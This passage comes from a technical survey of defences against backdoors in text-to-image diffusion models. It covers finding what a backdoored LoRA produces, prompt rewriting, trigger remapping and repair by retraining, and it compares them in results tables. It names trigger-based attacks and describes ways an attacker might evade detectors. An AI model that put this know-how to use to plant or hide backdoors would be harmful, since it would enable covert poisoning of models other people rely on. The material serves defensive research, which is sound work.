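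The same study's own detector learns how benign generations normally change from one step to the next. It worked best in steps 16 to 30 of 50 and worst in the first 15. In the experiments that switched prompts partway through, however, the earliest steps determined whether the target appeared. Both results could hold if a trigger acts early but is easiest to detect later, once its effects have spread through the picture.

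### Finding what the trigger produces

A trigger is only half of a backdoor, and the weights store the other half separately. Any weight change can be written as a sum of simple parts:

$$\Delta W = \sum_j \sigma_j\,u_j v_j^\top$$

Each part measures how far the input points along $v_j$, multiplies the result by the strength $\sigma_j$, and adds that much of $u_j$ to the output. The right singular vectors $v_j$ are therefore the input directions the LoRA responds to, and the left singular vectors $u_j$ are the directions it adds to the output. Liu and Zhang's approximation has a single part, with $v$ along the trigger's vector $\bar h$ and $u$ along the sum of the gradients.

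TokenScanner looks for inputs that get a strong response, so it can find a trigger without revealing the target. Africa and colleagues worked on identifying the target. They wanted to detect LoRAs made to produce child sexual abuse material without generating any images, and they tested their method only on harmless stand-ins. It takes the strongest left singular vector from each value projection in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trains a simple classifier on these vectors.

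On 957 benign LoRAs, the classifier distinguished seven kinds of training subject, such as birds, textures and faces, with an AUROC of 97.6%. In another test, it identified whether a LoRA had learned child, youth or adult faces with an AUROC of 99.3%.

Africa and colleagues then trained 60 LoRAs to show an age group only when the prompt contained the trigger "sks person". They also trained these LoRAs on ordinary pictures to keep their normal behaviour harmless. The classifier identified the hidden age group with an AUROC of 83%. This is good, but less impressive than they suggest, because they compare it with a chance level of 33%, when guessing gives an AUROC of 50%. The classifier also perfectly separated these LoRAs from 60 that had learned the age group without a trigger. Only the backdoored LoRAs were trained on the extra pictures, so it may have detected the effect of those pictures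 rather than the trigger.

This approach can detect whether a LoRA has learned a particular kind of subject, but only after someone trains a classifier for that kind. When Africa and colleagues instead looked for anything unusual, without using information about age, they picked out the age LoRAs no better than chance (49%).

### Searching for a prompt that reveals the subject

Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, tried to find out what a LoRA produces without starting from a list of possibilities. Their method, SCOPE, searches for a prompt that makes the LoRA generate its main training subject. The prompt doesn't have to contain the original trigger.

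In the first stage, SCOPE searches for words that align with the two strongest right singular vectors in each of the layers it checks. It scores a text vector, scaled to length one and written $\hat h$, by

$$g(h) = (v_1 \cdot \hat h)^2\,(v_2 \cdot \hat h)^2$$

The product is high only if the vector aligns with both directions. SCOPE builds prompts from the best words and phrases and improves them over 100 rounds of recombination and random changes, without generating any images.

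The second stage generates pictures from a short list of these prompts, with and without the LoRA, using the same starting noise. It drops a prompt if the LoRA's pictures are less similar to one another than the base model's are. It then favours prompts whose LoRA pictures resemble those from the other remaining prompts and differ from the base model's.

Qiu and colleagues measured the average cosine distance between the CLIP vectors of the resulting pictures and the average vector of reference pictures of the true subject, where lower is better. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SCOPE scored 0.114, compared with 0.383 for the next best method that had no information about the subject and 0.183 for a method given pictures of it. When SCOPE used random directions instead of the strongest singular vectors, the distance rose to 0.334, so the search clearly depended on the weights.

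The prompts look odd but often contain pieces of the trigger. For a LoRA of the video-game character Chun-Li, the best prompt included several made-up words containing "chunli". For a watercolour style, the best prompt combined "watercolour" with phrases about magical forests.

Such words help partly because they describe the subject. To remove this help, Qiu and colleagues trained pairs of LoRAs, each pair on the same pictures of a real or invented person. One LoRA in each pair had a readable name as its trigger, and the other had a meaningless string of letters and digits.

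| Base model | Subject | Readable name | Meaningless string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Real people | 0.078 | 0.224 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Invented people | 0.178 | 0.292 |
| SDXL | Real people | 0.111 | 0.204 |
| SDXL | Invented people | 0.212 | 0.358 |
| Both | All | 0.129 | 0.252 |

The average distance nearly doubled but stayed below 0.3, the limit Qiu and colleagues use for a match. The distance for invented people on SDXL was above that limit. SCOPE can therefore often reveal a subject whose trigger has no meaning, though less accurately.

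It may be possible to bring out the face without finding the trigger. In every training caption, a general word for the subject came directly after the trigger, and DreamBooth's language drift shows that such a word can take on the subject's appearance. A prompt about a person might then be enough.

Qiu and colleagues also tested the search against a publisher who tries to evade it by training the LoRA to spread its changes over many directions. This training reduced the concentration by about 90%, and 86% of the LoRAs could still draw their subject. SCOPE failed on only 4% of those.

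Each of these LoRAs had one main subject, and its trigger appeared in every caption. A LoRA that draws attractive cars but draws a cat when the prompt contains "cool car" is a harder case, because SCOPE looks for the dominant subject and might return the cars. Qiu and colleagues warn that failing to find a hidden subject doesn't show that a LoRA is harmless.

Once TokenScanner has found a likely trigger, an auditor may be able to name its target more directly by calculating the keys and values that the altered model gives the trigger, then looking for the word to which the clean model gives the most similar ones. This should return the target for EvilEdit, since the edit optimises for that match, but no word should match well if the trigger takes a separate route through the denoiser. No published study seems to have tried this method.

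## Can the link be removed?

Someone who discovers a backdoor in a model may have no clean version to switch to, for example because they have already fine-tuned the model on private pictures. Ordinary fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor, since BadT2I's patch survived 10,000 steps of it. Researchers have tried to stop triggers by changing the prompt, the trigger's representation, the unfinished picture or the denoiser's weights. These methods differ in what the defender must know beforehand, and some stop the trigger but leave the link in the model.

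### Changing the prompt

A defender can change the prompt without knowing the trigger or the target and without access to the weights. Chew and colleagues (2024) randomly altered prompts before passing them to the text encoder. They replaced non-Latin look-alike letters with Latin ones, swapped some words for synonyms or translations, and added small misspellings. For example, "white cat" could become "white gato" and "beautiful car" could become "beautful car".

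On Stable Diffusion 1.4, altering the text of prompts lowered the attacks' success rate from 100% to zero for both Rickrolling and textual inversion, and from nearly 100% to about 30% for VillanDiffusion. Replacing a look-alike letter with a Latin one deletes Rickrolling's trigger, and a misspelling breaks the exact phrase that textual inversion needs. VillanDiffusion changes the denoiser, which may also respond to words that resemble the trigger.

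EvilEdit is harder to defeat with synonyms. In *PEPPER*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2025) changed its trigger "beautiful cat" to "pretty neko" (*neko* is Japanese for cat), and the model still drew a zebra. This fits EvilEdit's formula if the two phrases have similar vectors. With the trigger "mb pen", replacing words with synonyms left the attack's success rate at 100%, and the random changes from 2024 lowered it only to 32%.

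PEPPER therefore uses more distant words. It uses the language model GPT-4.1 to write a longer caption whose words differ in meaning but describe something that looks the same. For example, "latte coffee" becomes a "creamy caramel-colored steamed milk beverage". The table shows how often, according to GPT-4o, the target appeared in images generated from short prompts, such as "a photo of" plus the trigger, and from 100 realistic captions with the trigger added.

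| Attack and trigger | Short prompts | Short, with PEPPER | Long prompts | Long, with PEPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, two look-alike letters | 94% and 99% | 0% | 52% and 59% | 0% |
| Textual inversion, "beautiful car" | 100% | 0% | 42% | 0% |
| VillanDiffusion, "sks" | 53% | 0% | 39% | 3% |
| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | 100% | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | 100% | 21% | 5% | 5% |
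| EvilEdit, "mb pen" | 100% | 0% | 1% | 1% |

PEPPER stopped both encoder-side attacks completely, but VillanDiffusion's trigger, "latte coffee", mostly still worked. One possible reason is that VillanDiffusion's training captions described faces. If none of them mentioned a drink, the denoiser had no examples showing that other descriptions of coffee should have no effect.

The long prompts are a poor test of PEPPER's effect on EvilEdit, because the attack hardly worked on them even without PEPPER. Chew and colleagues suggest that a longer prompt leaves less attention for the trigger, since each image position's attention weights must add up to one. This can only be part of the reason, because the extra words replace padding and the number of token positions stays the same. The trigger's vector also changes in longer prompts, which probably contributes.

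Rewriting lowers image quality. In the long-prompt test, it raised the FID on benign captions by 8 to 10 points, which Chew and colleagues attribute mostly to small changes in style. The language model also has to infer a meaning for a meaningless trigger. It rewrote "a photo of sks" as a description of a photograph of sporting rifles, presumably because SKS is the name of a rifle. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, worked about as well as GPT-4.1, so the method doesn't depend on an expensive service.

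PEPPER rewrites the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. The new wording produces text vectors that the altered weights respond to less strongly, but the model will still produce the target if the trigger reaches it. Chew and colleagues accept this because they designed PEPPER for people who can't access the weights. It can protect users of an online service whose operator rewrites every prompt, but anyone with their own copy of the model can skip the rewriting.

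### Mapping the trigger to an empty prompt

After T2IShield finds a trigger in a flagged prompt, it can edit the model so that the trigger has the same representation as an empty prompt. The defender needs the model's weights and a triggered prompt, but not a clean model or knowledge of the target. Wang and colleagues tried this with two existing editing methods: UCE, which changes the key and value projections, and ReFACT, which changes the text encoder.

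They tested eight triggers for each of two attacks, with 100 prompts per trigger. They measured the success rate and used CLIP to measure how similar the pictures were to those from the same prompts without the trigger. The table shows averages over the eight triggers.

| Attack | Success before repair | After UCE | After ReFACT | Similarity before repair | After UCE | After ReFACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
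| Rickrolling | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| VillanDiffusion | 98.5% | 41% | 1% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

UCE stopped every Rickrolling trigger from producing its target, but the pictures were hardly any closer to what the user had asked for, as measured by the similarity scores. Wang and colleagues suggest that meaningless tokens are harder to edit in cross-attention than in the text encoder.

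Another possible explanation is the order of the calculations. When a Rickrolling attack overrides the whole prompt, the encoder fills the other words' vectors with the trigger's content before they reach UCE's edited projections. UCE can block that content but can't bring back the lake or the boats. ReFACT works inside the encoder, where it can stop the trigger from spreading to the other words.

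ReFACT works against VillanDiffusion for a different reason. The backdoor is in the denoiser, which the edit doesn't change, but the encoder no longer gives the trigger the vector that the denoiser learned to respond to. The link is still there, and another word with a vector similar to the trigger's original one might activate it.

The near-perfect results for ReFACT apply only when T2IShield has found the right token. Chew and colleagues got much worse results when they tested T2IShield as a baseline for PEPPER. On short prompts, the two Rickrolling triggers still worked in 46% and 71% of images, and "beautiful car" worked in 100%. The main difficulty may have been finding the trigger, since textual inversion doesn't produce the similar attention maps that T2IShield looks for.

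An empty prompt is also a poor replacement for an ordinary word. If the trigger is "coffee", the repaired model may no longer produce pictures of coffee. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* argues that words related to the target may stay damaged even after the trigger is disabled. Once T2IShield had found the trigger, the edit took 63 seconds with ReFACT or 5 seconds with UCE.

### Replacing the affected part of the picture

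Jha, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning*, correct the latent while the model generates the image. The defender has to know the trigger but doesn't need a clean model. As they describe it, the method blends latents and doesn't retrain the model, despite the word "unlearning" in the title.

It first runs the backdoored model on prompts with and without the trigger and averages the latents of each group. The difference between the averages represents the trigger's effect:

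$$h_{\text{trigger}} = \mu_{\text{triggered}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}$$

In a new picture, the method looks for regions whose latents resemble this effect and replaces them with latents from a clean generation. It corrects the surrounding area less strongly, then blurs the result slightly to hide the edges.

Jha and colleagues tested the method on BadT2I in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The method removed the patch from all of the more than 100 test pictures. The pictures also scored higher on CLIP-IQA, which uses CLIP to rate how good a picture looks regardless of the prompt (0.702, compared with 0.650 for the backdoored model). The method only partly removed a black-and-white style, and they give no success rate for it. A style affects the whole picture, so there is no separate region to replace.

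I find it hard to see when a defender would need this method. The clean latents come from a prompt without the trigger. A defender who knows the trigger could delete it from the prompt and use the image that results.

### Using the model's own benign output as a teacher

*Sealing The Backdoor* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, also starts from the observation that a backdoored model still draws correctly without the trigger, but uses it to retrain the denoiser. The backdoored model acts as a teacher when given a benign prompt. A student with the same starting weights receives that prompt with the trigger added and learns to copy the teacher. The defender needs the trigger and the backdoored model's weights, but no clean model or original training data.

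The first loss compares the noise predictions of the teacher, $P_t$, and the student, $P_s$:

$$L_{\text{pred}} = \frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i,j,k}\bigl(P_t(i,j,k) - P_s(i,j,k)\bigr)^2$$

where $W$, $H$ and $C$ are the width, height and number of channels of the prediction. The second loss compares their attention maps for each of the $N$ tokens:

$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{NWH}\sum_{n,i,j}\bigl(M_t^{n}(i,j) - M_s^{n}(i,j)\bigr)^2$$

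Here $W$ and $H$ are the width and height of the maps. Training minimises $(1-\alpha)L_{\text{pred}} + \alpha L_{\text{attn}}$, with $\alpha = 0.5$.

The teacher has no attention map for the trigger, because the trigger isn't in its prompt. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues tried three substitutes: random noise, which scatters the trigger's attention over the picture; a black image, which removes that attention; and the map of a random word. They tested each version on BadT2I with 100 prompts and had people judge whether the patch or the black-and-white style was gone.

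| Repair | Patches removed | CLIP-IQA, patch | Styles removed | CLIP-IQA, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.650 | – | 0.702 |
| Fine-tuning on the original pictures | 97% | 0.674 | 81% | 0.637 |
| Concept erasure | 20% | 0.584 | 59% | 0.714 |
| Noise predictions only | 97% | 0.693 | 90% | 0.705 |
| With attention, random noise | 100% | 0.689 | 85% | 0.714 |
| With attention, black image | 98% | 0.707 | 93% | 0.716 |
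| With attention, random word | 45% | 0.668 | 76% | 0.712 |

Nearly all of the backdoor removal comes from copying the noise predictions. Adding the best attention target removed the backdoor from only three more pictures out of 100, for both patches and styles. The best attention target was different for each, but black images did well on both, so they would be the safer choice for a defender who doesn't know the backdoor's target. In example pictures, the attention loss also kept the scene closer to the original.

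When Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues trained with the attention loss alone ($\alpha = 1$), the repair removed none of the patches. Attention maps don't include the value vectors, so a model can learn to produce much more normal maps and still draw the patch. The random-word version may have failed for a similar reason, since it trains the model to attend to the trigger somewhere in the picture, which lets the trigger's value vector affect the image.

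A defender needs only part of the trigger. When the trigger was "New Trigger", training on "New" alone removed the patch from 99% of pictures, and training on "Trigger" alone removed it from 95%. The imprecision that lets fragments of a trigger activate a backdoor apparently also makes the link easier to remove.

As with the previous method, a defender who knows the whole trigger could filter it out of prompts. Retraining repairs the weights themselves, so it also protects people who don't use the filter. It also suppresses the trigger when the defender knows only part of it.

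### Why a patch resists erasure by name

The concept-erasure baseline in the table is ESD, one of the methods Braun and colleagues tested. It fine-tunes the denoiser to steer away from whatever a given word produces. Longer training still left most patches in place. ESD removed 9% of them after 200 epochs, 20% after 400 and 13% after 600, and the pictures became blurred.

To erase birds, a defender can give ESD the word "bird". No word names a patch of pixels, so the defender has to give ESD the trigger instead. ESD then learns to move the picture away from the trigger's effect, but it isn't told what should replace the patch in the corner. Jha and colleagues add that ESD changes the whole picture when only a small region needs repair.

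Self-distillation avoids both problems. The teacher's prediction provides the correct content for the corner, and the student's prediction already matches the teacher's nearly everywhere else. Most of the error therefore comes from the patch, and training corrects little else. ESD may have done better on the black-and-white style because that style covers the whole picture and has a name, but 59% is still a poor result.

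### Repairing a model without knowing the trigger

All the model repairs described so far depend on finding the trigger. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) requires one prompt that activates the backdoor and a second model that draws the same prompt normally, but nobody has to know which word is responsible. (This team is unrelated to the T2IShield team.)

Their detector compares the denoiser's noise predictions at neighbouring time steps:

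$$\mathrm{TNC}_t(c) = \mathrm{MSE}\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c),\ \epsilon_\theta(x_{t-1},t-1,c)\bigr)$$

MSE is the mean squared error, and TNC stands for temporal noise consistency. During a benign generation, the prediction changes smoothly from step to step. A trigger makes it jump at certain steps. To decide what counts as a jump, the detector uses 500 benign prompts to calculate the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ at each step. It flags a prompt if the value exceeds

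$$\tau_t = \mu_t + k_t\,\sigma_t$$

at any step in the first 60% of the generation. The factor $k_t$ lies between 2.5 and 6 and is larger at the steps where benign prompts vary less, which prevents false alarms there.

An outside auditor can run this check without seeing the weights, as long as the company that runs the model shares the model's noise predictions. The detector's accuracy averaged 86.1% over five attacks, compared with 75.1% for NaviT2I. But it was only about 75% for EvilEdit and for a DreamBooth backdoor, so some triggers would be missed and never repaired.

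An attacker who knows about the detector might try to make the trigger act only in the last 40% of generation, when the picture is nearly finished. Wang and colleagues tested this by training BadT2I's patch only on those time steps, and the attack never worked. Training only on the earlier, noisier steps gave a 100% success rate. This agrees with the experiments that switched prompts partway through, and it is stronger evidence that a patch trigger has to act early.

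The detector identifies suspicious time steps, and the repair trains the model only on noisy pictures from those steps. Knowing the steps doesn't show which part of the network to replace, because the denoiser uses the same weights at every step. The affected steps were the first 20% of the generation for BadT2I and the first 60% for EvilEdit and DreamBooth.

The training data come from the single flagged prompt. A language model writes 100 longer versions that keep the original text word for word, so the trigger must still be in there somewhere. For each version, the clean model draws a reference picture $x_{\text{ref}}$ and the backdoored model draws a picture $x_{\text{bd}}$. The first loss is the ordinary denoising loss for the reference picture and the triggered prompt $c$:

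$$L_{\text{ref}} = \lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_{\text{ref},t}, t, c) - \epsilon\rVert_2^2$$

This is close to what Zhai and colleagues did when they removed BadT2I's patch by putting the trigger in front of ordinary captions. The second loss is the cosine similarity between the model's predictions for the two pictures:

$$L_{\text{decouple}} = \cos\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(x_{\text{ref},t}, t, c),\ \epsilon_\theta(x_{\text{bd},t}, t, c)\bigr)$$

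Minimising this term makes the predictions differ, which should disrupt the path that leads to the target. The term has a weight of only 0.1 in the total loss because it can also damage the pictures.

Wang and colleagues compared this repair with UCE and ReFACT on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows how often each trigger still worked. The last column gives the average FID between benign pictures from the tested model and those from a clean one.

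| Repair | BadT2I patch, invisible character | BadT2I patch, sentence | EvilEdit, dog to zebra | DreamBooth, dog to toy | FID, benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 46.8% | 92.9% | 42.9 |
| ReFACT | 0.5% | 74.5% | 37.3% | 81.7% | 43.0 |
| UCE | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 91.4% | 90.2 |
| Backdoor Sentinel, first loss only | 43.9% | 54.4% | 18.7% | 39.6% | 42.0 |
| Backdoor Sentinel, all time steps | 43.0% | 41.8% | 10.2% | 23.8% | 43.5 |
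| Backdoor Sentinel | 0% | 0% | 4% | 2% | 42.4 |

An edit that starts from the trigger can remove a patch. ReFACT did this for single-character triggers, where ESD's steering fails, by giving the trigger the representation of an empty prompt. It mostly failed with triggers of several tokens.

UCE stopped three of the four triggers, but two of those edits ruined benign pictures, raising their FID above 110. Wang and colleagues attribute the damage from editing the invisible character to its lack of meaning, but that can't explain the damage from editing "beautiful dog", an ordinary phrase. With EvilEdit, UCE also failed to restore the dog because it mapped "beautiful dog" to an empty prompt. Backdoor Sentinel instead gives the model reference pictures of what a beautiful dog should look like.

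Backdoor Sentinel made benign pictures slightly worse for the first three backdoors, raising the FID by 4 to 8 points. The average FID doesn't show this because benign pictures became much better for DreamBooth, where the FID fell from 54.8 to 35.1. The DreamBooth backdoor had apparently damaged benign pictures, and the repair undid some of that damage.

Restricting the training to certain time steps mainly saves time. With this restriction, the repair took 50 training steps, or about three minutes on one A100 graphics processor. Training on all time steps also worked against the sentence trigger, lowering its success rate to 0.3%. However, it took 200 training steps and did more harm to benign pictures (an FID of 50.6 compared with 46.6).

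A defender with a clean copy of the same model could use that copy instead of repairing the backdoored one, so the method is more useful when the backdoored model has abilities that the clean one lacks. Wang and colleagues repaired SDXL with reference pictures from the older Stable Diffusion 1.4, and each trigger then worked in at most 5.5% of images. The tests did not measure whether a repaired model keeps abilities that the reference model lacks, such as drawing a company's own products.

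### Matching the repair to the backdoor

The repairs are hard to rank because researchers tested them on different attacks:

| Repair | What the defender needs | Encoder-side attacks tested | Denoiser-side attacks tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEPPER | Control of the prompt | Rickrolling, textual inversion | VillanDiffusion, EvilEdit | One rewrite per prompt |
| Mapping the trigger to an empty prompt | Trigger, weights | Rickrolling | VillanDiffusion, BadT2I, EvilEdit, DreamBooth | 5 to 63 seconds, plus finding the trigger |
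| Spatial attention unlearning | Trigger, access to latents | None | BadT2I | A second generation per picture |
| Self-distillation | Trigger or part of it, weights | None | BadT2I | 75 epochs of training |
| Backdoor Sentinel | One triggered prompt, weights, a clean model | None | BadT2I, EvilEdit, DreamBooth | About 3 minutes of training |

Several methods work almost perfectly for a patch. Self-distillation has the best measured result for a style, at 93%, though Backdoor Sentinel's tests didn't include a style. Backdoor Sentinel has the best results for objects among the methods that change the model. Self-distillation would be awkward for objects, because deleting the trigger "beautiful cat" from a prompt also deletes the cat, and the teacher would draw the wrong scene, so the defender would have to know which part of the trigger to keep.

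The methods that retrain the denoiser have not been shown to work on encoder-side backdoors, and they may not work well. If a triggered prompt and "A photo of Rick Astley dancing" have nearly the same text embedding, a denoiser that learns to draw a lake for one will tend to draw a lake for the other. The denoiser would also have to guess which scene to draw, since every triggered prompt has much the same embedding. Retraining the encoder should work better, because the two prompts are still different when they enter it.

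Wang and colleagues cite a defence designed for this part of the model, *Backdoor Defense for Text Encoders in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), but left it out of their comparison. A simpler remedy for Stable Diffusion 1 is to download the original CLIP text encoder and put it back, which works because the model's developers never changed it. This completely removes a backdoor like Rickrolling's, along with any damage to related words, unless someone has also altered the denoiser.
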